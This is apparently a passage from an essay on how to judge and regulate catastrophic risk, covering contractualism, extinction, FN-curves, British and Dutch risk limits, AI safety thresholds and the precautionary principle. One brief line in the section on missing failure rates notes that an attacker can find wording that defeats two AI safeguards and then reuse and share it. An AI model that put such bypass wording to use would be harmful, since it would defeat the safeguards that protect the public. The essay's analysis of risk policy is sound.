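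Steuwer prefers to ask whether the victims' fate is already fixed. Suppose B releases a microbe that kills only people with a rare gene, which 8,000 people have. Nobody knows who they are, but each faces certain death and so has a full complaint. If pure chance picked the victims later, each person would have only a one-in-a-million complaint, and Steuwer would accept the project. I doubt many people would think this difference could justify 8,000 deaths for a leg. But Steuwer's point about hidden victims matters in practice, because some people are much more vulnerable than others to a microbe or a toxic particle, and a developer can't excuse harming them by saying that nobody knew who they were.

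Francis's own solution is to add up serious harms but not trivial ones, so enough broken legs could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. A small risk of death counts as serious because death is serious. Francis would remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die rather than save 100 Texans from certain death, since that saves 800 lives on average. On this view A and B are equally bad again, and saving a leg would not justify either. This seems the most convincing of the contractualist answers, because it doesn't allow thousands of people to be sacrificed for a leg and doesn't favour larger disasters.

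### Equal risks and fewer catastrophes

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that distributing risk fairly can conflict with having fewer catastrophes, though both aims seem reasonable.

Take two people whose risks of death, p and q, are independent. The chance that both die is pq, and the chance that exactly one dies is p + q − 2pq. If one death has badness D₁ and two deaths have badness D₂, the expected badness is

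(p + q) × D₁ + pq × (D₂ − 2D₁).

Suppose the two risks must total 20%. Then pq is zero if one person bears all of the risk, and 1% if each bears 10%. The equal split is better only if D₂ is less than 2D₁, that is, if two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, so they must prefer the unequal split.

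Surveys suggest that people often prefer to spread a risk equally. Rheinberger and Treich describe one in which 53 people had to distribute a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one preferred giving everybody a 10% risk of death to giving half of them 5% and the other half 15%, although the equal split makes very high death tolls more likely. But Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, found that 100 of 118 people preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person in 100 to a separate 1% risk for each, which could kill more than one. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the separate risks. Most such surveys involve fewer than 1,000 imaginary deaths, so they are a poor guide to project A.

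Keeney's proof also assumes that one person's death makes another's no more likely. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this assumption limits the proof's relevance. Project A is an extreme case of linked deaths, because everyone lives or dies together. Individual risks are equal under both projects, so someone who wants to avoid catastrophes can choose B without distributing risk less equally.

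Developers can sometimes reduce the chance of catastrophe without shifting risk onto anyone. The American president and vice-president, for example, don't fly together. If each plane has a probability p of crashing, flying separately doesn't change either person's risk, but it cuts the chance of losing both from p to p². A company might similarly divide a hazardous stock between isolated sites, provided that the extra sites don't add new dangers.

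Equality of outcomes would be a strange reason to prefer A to B. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together, because that almost removes the chance that some will survive to mourn the others. By the same reasoning, A is better than B, which leaves thousands of bereaved families. But this counts the absence of mourners as a point in favour of killing everyone.

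### What extinction adds

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to think the biggest difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. With today's population, the first war would leave 80 million survivors. Their descendants might rebuild and live on Earth for a very long time, and the second war would prevent all those lives.

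Suppose another 800 billion people will live if humanity avoids extinction. Project A's expected loss then rises from 8,000 lives to 808,000, because A has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing all those later lives. Project B would hardly affect how many people live in the future, so A becomes about 100 times worse.

Baum and Wilson defend counting future lives equally with present ones by comparing a preference for our own time with racism and sexism. They also imagine someone choosing policies without knowing which member of society they will be. These arguments work well for future people who will exist whatever we do, but are less convincing for people who will never exist if humanity dies out, since nobody could turn out to be one of them.

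A common reply is that we have duties to make people's lives go well but no duty to create more happy people, and that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Zameska gives a contractualist reason for a similar view. Suppose you must either fire a revolver at someone, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected deaths are equal, but Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists, while the box may be empty, in which case there is nobody in it to whom you owe a justification. By the same reasoning, people who never exist because of extinction can have no complaint about it.

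Critics find this one-sided. Most people think that a possible child's certain misery is a reason not to conceive it, and critics ask why certain happiness isn't a reason to conceive it. A defender can reply that a miserable child would exist to complain, whereas nobody exists to complain if a happy child is never conceived. That reply is coherent, but it implies that the lives prevented by human extinction would not make extinction any worse.

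Other people discount later lives instead of ignoring them. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today. If the 800 billion future people are born at a steady rate over 8,000 years, together they count for about 10 billion people today. A's expected loss is then about 18,000 lives, still more than twice B's. Some contractualists would give future people little weight for a different reason. Francis cites the philosopher Emma Curran, who has argued that a tiny chance of helping each future person gives that person only a weak claim, which the stronger claims of people alive now can outweigh.

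Duties to people who will exist anyway are much less controversial. If a nanomaterial will remain in the soil and cause cancer in the twenty-second century, its maker has a strong reason to stop selling it, whatever we owe to merely possible people. But as Parfit noticed, large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children. Some of the victims might therefore never have been born if the maker had acted differently, and if their lives are still worth living, they can't say that its decision made them worse off. Parfit thought such choices were still wrong, and concluded that we need a better explanation of why.

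### Consent

People may accept great dangers for themselves, as volunteers for risky medical trials do. Consent is much harder to obtain from a whole population. If everyone had to agree, any one of eight billion people could veto a project. Hansson points out that the same rule would let you stop anyone from driving in your town, and let your neighbours stop you from heating your house with coal.

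An alternative is to ask what people would accept if they didn't know their own position in society. Hansson objects that they might not agree on how to choose. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility, in which case they would accept A or B for a benefit that outweighed a one-in-a-million risk of death. People who cared only about the worst thing that could happen to them would presumably refuse both.

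Governments can accept some risks on behalf of their citizens. When an elected government licenses a chemical plant, those who object haven't consented, but they have had a vote and can campaign to close it. No government has that authority over people in other countries, where a virus or computer worm could easily spread. A treaty would bring in more governments, including some that nobody elected, but future people would still have no say. Nobody can therefore consent to such a risk on behalf of everyone it endangers, and a developer that expects to profit is especially badly placed to do so.

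Sharing the benefits is not the same as getting consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help, but may operate on an unconscious patient who needs it urgently. A population falls between these cases, because a developer can't ask everybody but can disclose the risk, answer objections and let public authorities stop the project. A developer that shares its profits but hides the danger has failed to take a step it could have taken.

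The benefits also have to reach the people at risk. Abbas, in *Businesses, Technological Innovations, and Responsibility*, argues that companies often choose risky innovations for profit, knowing that some harm will occur despite their precautions. If they don't compensate the victims, they profit while other people bear the harm. After project B, a developer with enough money could at least pay the families of the dead. With project A, people would have to receive any fair return beforehand, and a person who gets nothing from the project has no reason of their own to accept the risk.

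## How do industries that can kill many people set a tolerable risk?

Some governments have published figures for how much risk of mass death they will accept from a chemical plant, a nuclear reactor or an airliner. Under the Hand formula, an accident that kills ten times as many people counts the same if it is a tenth as likely. Some regulators are stricter, and a Dutch guideline for chemical sites calls for an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

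### Plotting frequency against deaths

Engineers compare these risks on an FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. To draw the curve for a site, engineers list the ways it could fail and estimate how often each failure would happen and how many people it would kill. They then add up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident.

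Suppose a chemical works could have two serious accidents. A fire would kill 12 people and has a yearly chance of 5 in a million, while a gas leak would kill 150 and has a yearly chance of 0.2 in a million. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least 100 people is then 0.2 in a million, and for at least 10 people it is 5.2 in a million. Plotting these frequencies against the number of deaths gives a curve for the site. A regulator can draw a line on the same graph to show the highest frequency it will tolerate, and object wherever the site's curve rises above it.

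A regulator that cares only about expected deaths will draw a neutral line, on which an accident that kills ten times as many people is tolerated one tenth as often. The line is steeper if the regulator is also averse to large accidents.

### The British limit and the duty to go below it

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE treats the highest risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and the lowest as "broadly acceptable". People may run the risks in between if they keep them as low as reasonably practicable. The unacceptable region starts where a person's yearly chance of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. A yearly chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

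These limits do not depend on how many people are exposed. The project described earlier, with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people, gives each person a yearly risk of death of only about 1 in 8 million, well within the broadly acceptable region.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political judgement about one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE applies the criterion directly only to major industrial sites, and warns that it may not suit other disasters, such as a burst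 dam. The 2001 document that sets out HSE's framework is now in the National Archives, but HSE said in June 2025 that it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

Even when a risk is within the limit, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the Hand formula, which excuses the omission as soon as the cost exceeds the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, valued a life at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggested ceiling on spending of ten times the benefit for firms close to the limit. Suppose a new valve would prevent half a death, on average, over its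 working life. The Hand formula would require a firm to spend up to £825,000 on it, and a factor of ten would raise that to £8.25 million.

The size of an accident can also affect this judgement. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But the withdrawn guidance also records a policy of not enforcing risk reductions when the number of people at risk was the only concern, so the pressure to reduce risk was weaker in practice.

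The UK government now agrees with the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce that the nuclear industry has become too cautious. The taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, define tolerable risk. The government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) criticised a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources. The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the industry, and asked an expert panel to clarify tolerable risk by June 2026. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

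### The Dutch line

The Dutch guideline is steeper. For a site that handles dangerous substances, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people should stay below

F = 10⁻³ / N².

*Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale projectbesluiten* (2023), a policy rule from the executive of the province of South Holland (Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland), lists frequencies of 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) for 100, and 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) for 1,000. For transport routes, the frequencies are ten times higher and apply to each kilometre.

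The chemical works in the example just meets the Dutch guideline for 10 deaths, but its frequency for 100 deaths is twice the guideline figure. It easily passes the British test. At 50 deaths, the British limit is 500 times the Dutch figure, but this comparison makes the Dutch approach look stricter than it is, because the Dutch figure has never been a limit. In 1993, the Dutch housing and environment minister defined it as a value for officials to weigh when deciding whether a development is acceptable.

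The Dutch Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, sets no standard value for group risk, the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people, according to Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*. Planners must still take group risk into account in zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people indoors. The Act keeps the individual risk limit at 1 in a million a year for homes and other vulnerable buildings. The province of South Holland continued to use the old national value for group risk as a reference, and its executive can approve a project that exceeds that value after considering safer alternatives and further precautions.

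### A million deaths

These criteria are easy to extend to pandemics and runaway software, though nobody designed them for either. The third column below starts from the same point as the Dutch line and then follows a neutral line. The fourth extends the British criterion along a neutral line, as HSE's withdrawn guidance did, giving F = 0.01/N.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch line | Neutral line from the same start | British criterion, extended |
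|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |

A frequency of 10⁻¹⁵ a year means once in a million billion years, and 10⁻¹⁰ means once in ten billion, about twice the age of the Earth. Experience can't confirm either. After n years without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. Confirming even the British figure of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million years without an accident, or 300,000 years at each of 1,000 identical laboratories.

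A developer could try to calculate the frequency instead. If three containment barriers each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 10⁻¹⁵. But an earthquake, a saboteur or a design error might defeat all three together. If the yearly chance of that is one in a million, the true figure is about a billion times higher than the calculated one.

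At this scale, the choice between a steep and a neutral line hardly matters, because nobody could show that a project met either. People can still use the lines to show that a project fails. The project that could kill a billion people has a one in a million chance of doing so each year, which is 100,000 times the 1 in 100 billion that the extended British criterion would allow.

Both criteria also apply to one site at a time. If 1,000 laboratories each had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of killing a million people, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 1 in 100,000 per year. A government that wanted to limit the total risk would have to set a much lower limit for each laboratory.

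### Aviation and American reactors

The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation, where a failure that would cause a catastrophe should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this limit with practice in AI. Certification guidance derives the limit from the accident record. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system faults together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic faults, so each could occur at most once in a billion hours.

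Manufacturers cannot test-fly a new design for a billion hours, so they calculate how often it will fail from the failure rates of its parts. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

The aviation limit is less strict than it looks because it applies to each hour of flight. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year is allowed a 3-in-a-million yearly chance of each catastrophic fault, 30 times the Dutch figure for 100 deaths. Passengers choose to fly, though, whereas people who live beside a chemical works may have had no say about it. The aviation limit is also the same for an airliner with 100 seats as for one with 500.

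The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986 that compare the risk from reactors with other risks people face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer. Those increases are about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year, respectively. Both goals concern individual risk, so they don't get stricter as more people move nearby. For the same reason, the billion-death project would meet the first goal.

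The commission also uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, which can be checked against experience. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five cores. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, so the world's reactors as a group have done worse than the American benchmark. Calculated risks also depend on people being willing to look for problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

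### Do large accidents deserve a stricter standard?

The main objection to the Dutch approach is that a death matters equally whether a person dies alone or with a thousand others, so money spent on preventing rare disasters might save more lives if spent on road safety. HSE moved toward this view in its now-withdrawn guidance, which had inspectors judge precautions mainly by expected deaths because researchers had recently questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight.

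A steep line can even increase the number of deaths. Suppose a company keeps a large store of toxic gas, with a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. That is 0.0001 expected deaths a year, but the accident's chance is a hundred times the Dutch frequency for 1,000 deaths. The company could instead divide the gas among 100 small depots, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing nine people. Expected deaths would be nine times higher, even though every depot would meet the Dutch limit on individual risk and none would count towards group risk, which starts at ten deaths.

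Those who think a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths may accept some of that downside. A steep line also provides a margin for error. A government soon notices if it has misjudged the number of road deaths, but it may not notice a wrong estimate for a one-in-a-billion accident until the accident happens. This is a reason to want a margin wherever estimates are poor, though, and estimates aren't always poorest for the accidents that would kill the most people.

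The objection does little to help a developer whose work could kill a million people. Even the neutral line, which counts every death equally, requires such an event to be far rarer than the developer could demonstrate.

### Numerical thresholds for AI

Leading AI companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A company can define these by a model's capabilities, its safeguards, how people will use it or estimates of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares thresholds based on computing power, capability and estimated risk. It concludes that testing a model's abilities doesn't necessarily replace estimating the risk, although estimates for new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions.

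Experts set acceptable failure rates for aviation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public set them for high-risk uses of AI, and that standards bodies turn them into enforceable rules. It argues that engineers and companies shouldn't choose these rates, and notes that no major jurisdiction has set any. Its examples, such as emergency medicine and collision avoidance, are closer to ordinary accidents than to mass harm, and even for these it finds no accident record from which to derive a rate.

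The British duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable still requires numbers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would look infinite in a risk assessment, and suggests that this duty eases the problem. It does so only if someone puts a finite value on the loss, because the cost of reducing the risk of an infinite loss could never be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At HSE's old value of a life, cutting the chance of killing eight billion people by one in a billion is worth about £13 million, so a company required to spend up to ten times the benefit would have to spend up to £132 million. The company would also have to know how much the precaution reduced the risk.

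AI companies use capability thresholds and marginal risk instead of numerical limits, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, sets its "High" threshold at capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" threshold at those that create a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability, because the framework gives no probabilities for specific risks.

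A capability threshold is based on what a model could help someone do and leaves out how often anyone would do it. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model to start a pandemic, its safeguards stop 99 of them, and the remaining person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. The yearly frequency of such a disaster is then 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the extended British figure. Nobody knows those three numbers for a real model, but a company that published its best guesses would let outsiders see how much risk it was willing to impose.

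Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people could do without it. This is a sensible measure for a single release, but the baseline can rise with each new model. If ten successive models each raise the yearly chance of an attack by a tenth, the chance will be about 2.6 times what it was at the start, but a company that compares its model only with the one before will find an increase of only a tenth.

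### Missing failure rates

An aircraft pump has a known failure rate because manufacturers have tested and used many identical pumps. An AI model has no comparable parts, since training adjusts its billions of weights together. The next model may also behave quite differently, which limits what anyone can learn from the last one's record. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe can seem less clear for AI than for nuclear energy, but they think AI developers can adapt the nuclear industry's practice of writing a structured argument that a system is safe.

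Misuse also makes risk harder to estimate, because attackers look for weaknesses. Suppose two safeguards each stop 999 out of 1,000 ordinary harmful requests. Multiplying their failure rates suggests that one request in a million will get through. But an attacker who finds wording that defeats both can reuse it and share it.

Even aviation doesn't calculate a failure rate for software as it does for pumps. Its main software standard, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. AI developers could do much the same and show their work to outside auditors. That would be evidence of careful engineering, but it wouldn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

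Setting a tolerable risk for engineered organisms is difficult for similar reasons. Van de Poel and Robaey (2017) write in *Safe-by-Design* that we have so little operating experience with synthetic biology and nanotechnology that some risks may appear only once people use them. One safeguard in biology is a kill switch, a genetic change that stops a cell from functioning outside its intended conditions. They cite an estimate that about one cell in a million escapes such mechanisms. A litre of dense bacterial culture can hold a trillion cells, so a million might survive a spill. Combining safeguards should lower the number, but mutations can disable them, and knowing how many cells survive isn't enough to estimate how likely they are to spread or kill anyone.

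Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Regulators have also sometimes banned a substance because they could find no control they trusted. Britain did this in 1967 with 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour. That ban was easier to justify because industry had alternatives, whereas a ban on research into a dangerous virus could delay a vaccine that no other work would produce.

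## How much precaution is justified when the probability is unknown?

A developer can't use the Hand formula without some idea of how probable the harm is. For a new organism or AI model, honest estimates may range from one in a thousand to one in a billion, and the formula can require extensive precautions at one end of that range and almost none at the other. Supporters of the precautionary principle want a rule for such cases, but they define the principle in several different ways.

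### From Rio to Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government may not wait for proof that a chemical is poisoning a river before it acts, but it may still decide that a particular ban would cost too much. Applying the Hand formula properly leads to the same conclusion, because a 10% chance of disaster counts as a tenth of the disaster.

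In January 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stricter principle. They called for precautions even where scientists had not fully established cause and effect, and said that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

How strict it is to require developers to prove their work safe depends on what counts as proof. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they sell it, and they can do so because a trial that goes wrong harms few people. Nobody can run a trial of an escaped virus. A laboratory that had to prove an escape impossible could never start work, but one that had to persuade independent reviewers that an escape was very unlikely might be able to. Baum and Wilson's proposed treaty on dangerous pathogens would require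 this milder kind of proof.

Other versions of the precautionary principle apply only to catastrophes and leave ordinary dangers to the standard of reasonable care. They are the most relevant to mass harm, and they developed partly in response to an objection to the Wingspread approach.

### Rules that forbid every option

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that strong precautionary principles forbid every option, including doing nothing. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm would stop a regulator from approving a heart drug early, because its side effects may kill people, and from waiting for proof of safety, because patients may die without the drug. Sunstein thought such rules seem to give advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, people can picture a laboratory accident more easily than the patients who die because a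 vaccine was never developed.

A defender of precaution could answer that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. A scientist whose escaped virus kills people has caused deaths, while one who never discovers a vaccine has only failed to prevent them. This distinction supports caution when developers decide whether to go ahead with their own work. It gives much less support to a legal ban, because a government that stops others from making a life-saving drug does more than fail to prevent deaths.

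Sunstein did not object to the Rio version of the precautionary principle, but he proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harm. If officials can estimate the probability of a disaster, he argued, they should count its full expected value, including knock-on losses such as panic and economic collapse. They might also pay something extra for safety, as a household does when it pays $1,200 a year to insure against fires that cost $1,000 a year on average. If officials cannot assign a probability, Sunstein would have them consider the option that eliminates the worst outcome, after looking at what they would give up by choosing it.

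### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is absurd as a general rule. John Harsanyi imagined someone with a dull job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. The plane might crash, so someone following maximin would keep the dull job.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls thought maximin made sense only under three conditions: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) builds a precautionary principle on these conditions and adds that the outcomes must be realistic. The Chicago job doesn't meet the first two conditions, since airlines have good crash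 statistics and the better job is worth a lot.

The figures in the table below are invented. In the first pair of choices, a laboratory can make a flu virus more contagious to learn which mutations to watch for, or can learn nearly as much from a disabled strain that cannot spread. In the other three, an AI company can train a powerful model now or wait two years, long enough to find and fix any fatal flaw in its safeguards.

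| Choice | If current safeguards are good enough | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Make the contagious virus | 10,500 lives saved | 10 million lives lost |
| Study the disabled strain | 10,000 lives saved | 10,000 lives saved |
| Train the AI model now | 1 million lives saved | 1 billion lives lost |
| Wait, and rivals wait too | 800,000 lives saved | 800,000 lives saved |
| Wait while a rival trains a similar model | 1 million lives saved | 1 billion lives lost |

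The laboratory meets Gardiner's conditions fairly well. Making the contagious virus has the higher expected value only if the chance of an escape is below about 1 in 20,000. If the credible estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the laboratory can't tell which option has the higher expected value, and it should study the disabled strain rather than risk ten million lives to save 500 more. If every credible estimate were below 1 in 20,000, the laboratory would know enough to use the ordinary calculation, even without an exact figure.

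The case changes if the disabled strain would teach the laboratory nothing. Studying the contagious virus would then offer 10,500 lives saved, compared with none from the disabled strain, and nobody could claim to care little about the difference. Expected value would favour the experiment if the chance of escape were below about 1 in 950. Gardiner's principle would no longer clearly apply, though someone could still object on grounds of consent or fairness.

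Frontier AI fits the principle less well. The probabilities are unreliable, but 200,000 people die if the company waits, which is hard to call a small loss. Waiting also guarantees nothing unless rivals wait too, because otherwise the worst possible outcome stays the same. The principle is therefore a much clearer guide for governments that could make every company wait than for one company acting alone.

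### Imagined catastrophes

Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), examined a rule against anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Such a rule would also forbid the precaution, because avoiding one catastrophe could always cause another. Carbon emissions might ruin the climate, but a treaty to cut them might bring on a depression that ends in nuclear war. Manson compared this to a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Similarly, an AI model might wipe out humanity, or it might find the cure for a plague that would otherwise do so.

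The mere possibility of catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify precaution. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) discuss the worry that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil. They reply that, without a plausible way for dropping the pencil to end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel out. Fears about a contagious virus don't cancel out, because viruses have escaped from laboratories before and how they spread is well understood.

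In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel proposed a test for precautions that he called proportionality. Every version of the principle combines a type of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. A remedy passes only if the harm and level of evidence that justify it don't also rule it out. Among the remedies that pass, the least costly is best. Suppose the rule is to stop any activity for which there is a known mechanism that could kill a million people. A ban on all virus research would probably fail, because it could prevent the development of a vaccine and so, by a known mechanism, lead to a million deaths. A requirement to use disabled strains wherever they would answer the research question would probably pass.

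This also answers Sunstein's objection while keeping precaution for risks short of catastrophe. But someone has to judge when the evidence for two dangers is equally good, and people on opposite sides of a dispute will often disagree about that.

Warnings of catastrophe can be prominent even when the evidence for them is weak. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017) criticises warnings about bioterrorists who design a plague in a garage. The only verified bioterrorist attacks meant to cause mass casualties were those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sprayed anthrax in 1993 so ineffectively that the police discovered the attacks only two years later. Killing a tenth of humanity would take an epidemic about twice as deadly as the 1918 flu, and the article points out that even this loss is finite, so it can't justify unlimited spending on prevention. The article also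 argues that a smaller attack would probably come first, and that governments would respond with controls that made a larger one much harder. It objects to precautions against "synthetic biology" as a whole because the term covers a lot of work with no bearing on weapons.

The call for targeted precautions is right, and is consistent with Steel's test. The prediction that a smaller attack would come first is less reassuring, because some microbes, unlike anthrax, spread from person to person. An attacker who releases one can't control how many people die, so the first release could be the catastrophic one. The history of terrorism also provides little evidence about accidents in well-equipped laboratories.

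At the other extreme, some people would lower the standard of evidence as the stakes rise. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this idea to AI by comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Like people who warn about AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to support them. Officials deciding whether to launch must rely on rough expert judgements, since not launching is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* accepts that such a rule could forbid almost anything if tiny probabilities were enough to trigger it, but argues that this objection doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny.

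### When the safety argument might be wrong

Sometimes a developer does have a probability, and it looks reassuringly small. Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The authors may have used the wrong theory, left something out of their model or made a mistake in the arithmetic. The overall chance of catastrophe is

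P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is 100 times the reported one in a billion. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both numbers, which gives one in a million. On either set of figures, almost all the risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Recalculating the one in a billion more precisely would hardly matter, whereas finding out whether the argument is sound would matter a great deal.

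An error rate of one in 1,000 is optimistic. A statistical study of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong on patients' charts, even though lives depend on them. Experts on dangerous experiments make mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

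A flawed argument might have overstated the risk rather than understated it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. For a reported risk of 10%, by contrast, a one-in-1,000 chance of error would make almost no difference.

Some projects can still be acceptable despite the possibility of error. A second argument for a project's safety can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is one in 10,000, the risk from error falls to one in 10 billion. Two teams that rely on the same theory or data don't achieve this reduction, however carefully each checks its calculations.

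The chance of catastrophe if a safety argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on how worried a sensible person would have been without the argument. Nobody sensible would worry about a pencil, even without an argument that it was safe. But if a virus spread easily and killed a third of its hosts, a flaw in the argument that it was safely contained would be very alarming.

### The particle colliders

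Physicists have debated this question about their own colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collided atomic nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical strange matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, a collider would have to produce it, and it would have to attract ordinary nuclei.

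The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have caused violent collisions across the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. As Ord and colleagues recount, an influential 1999 analysis used this to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. But the analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the reported risk.

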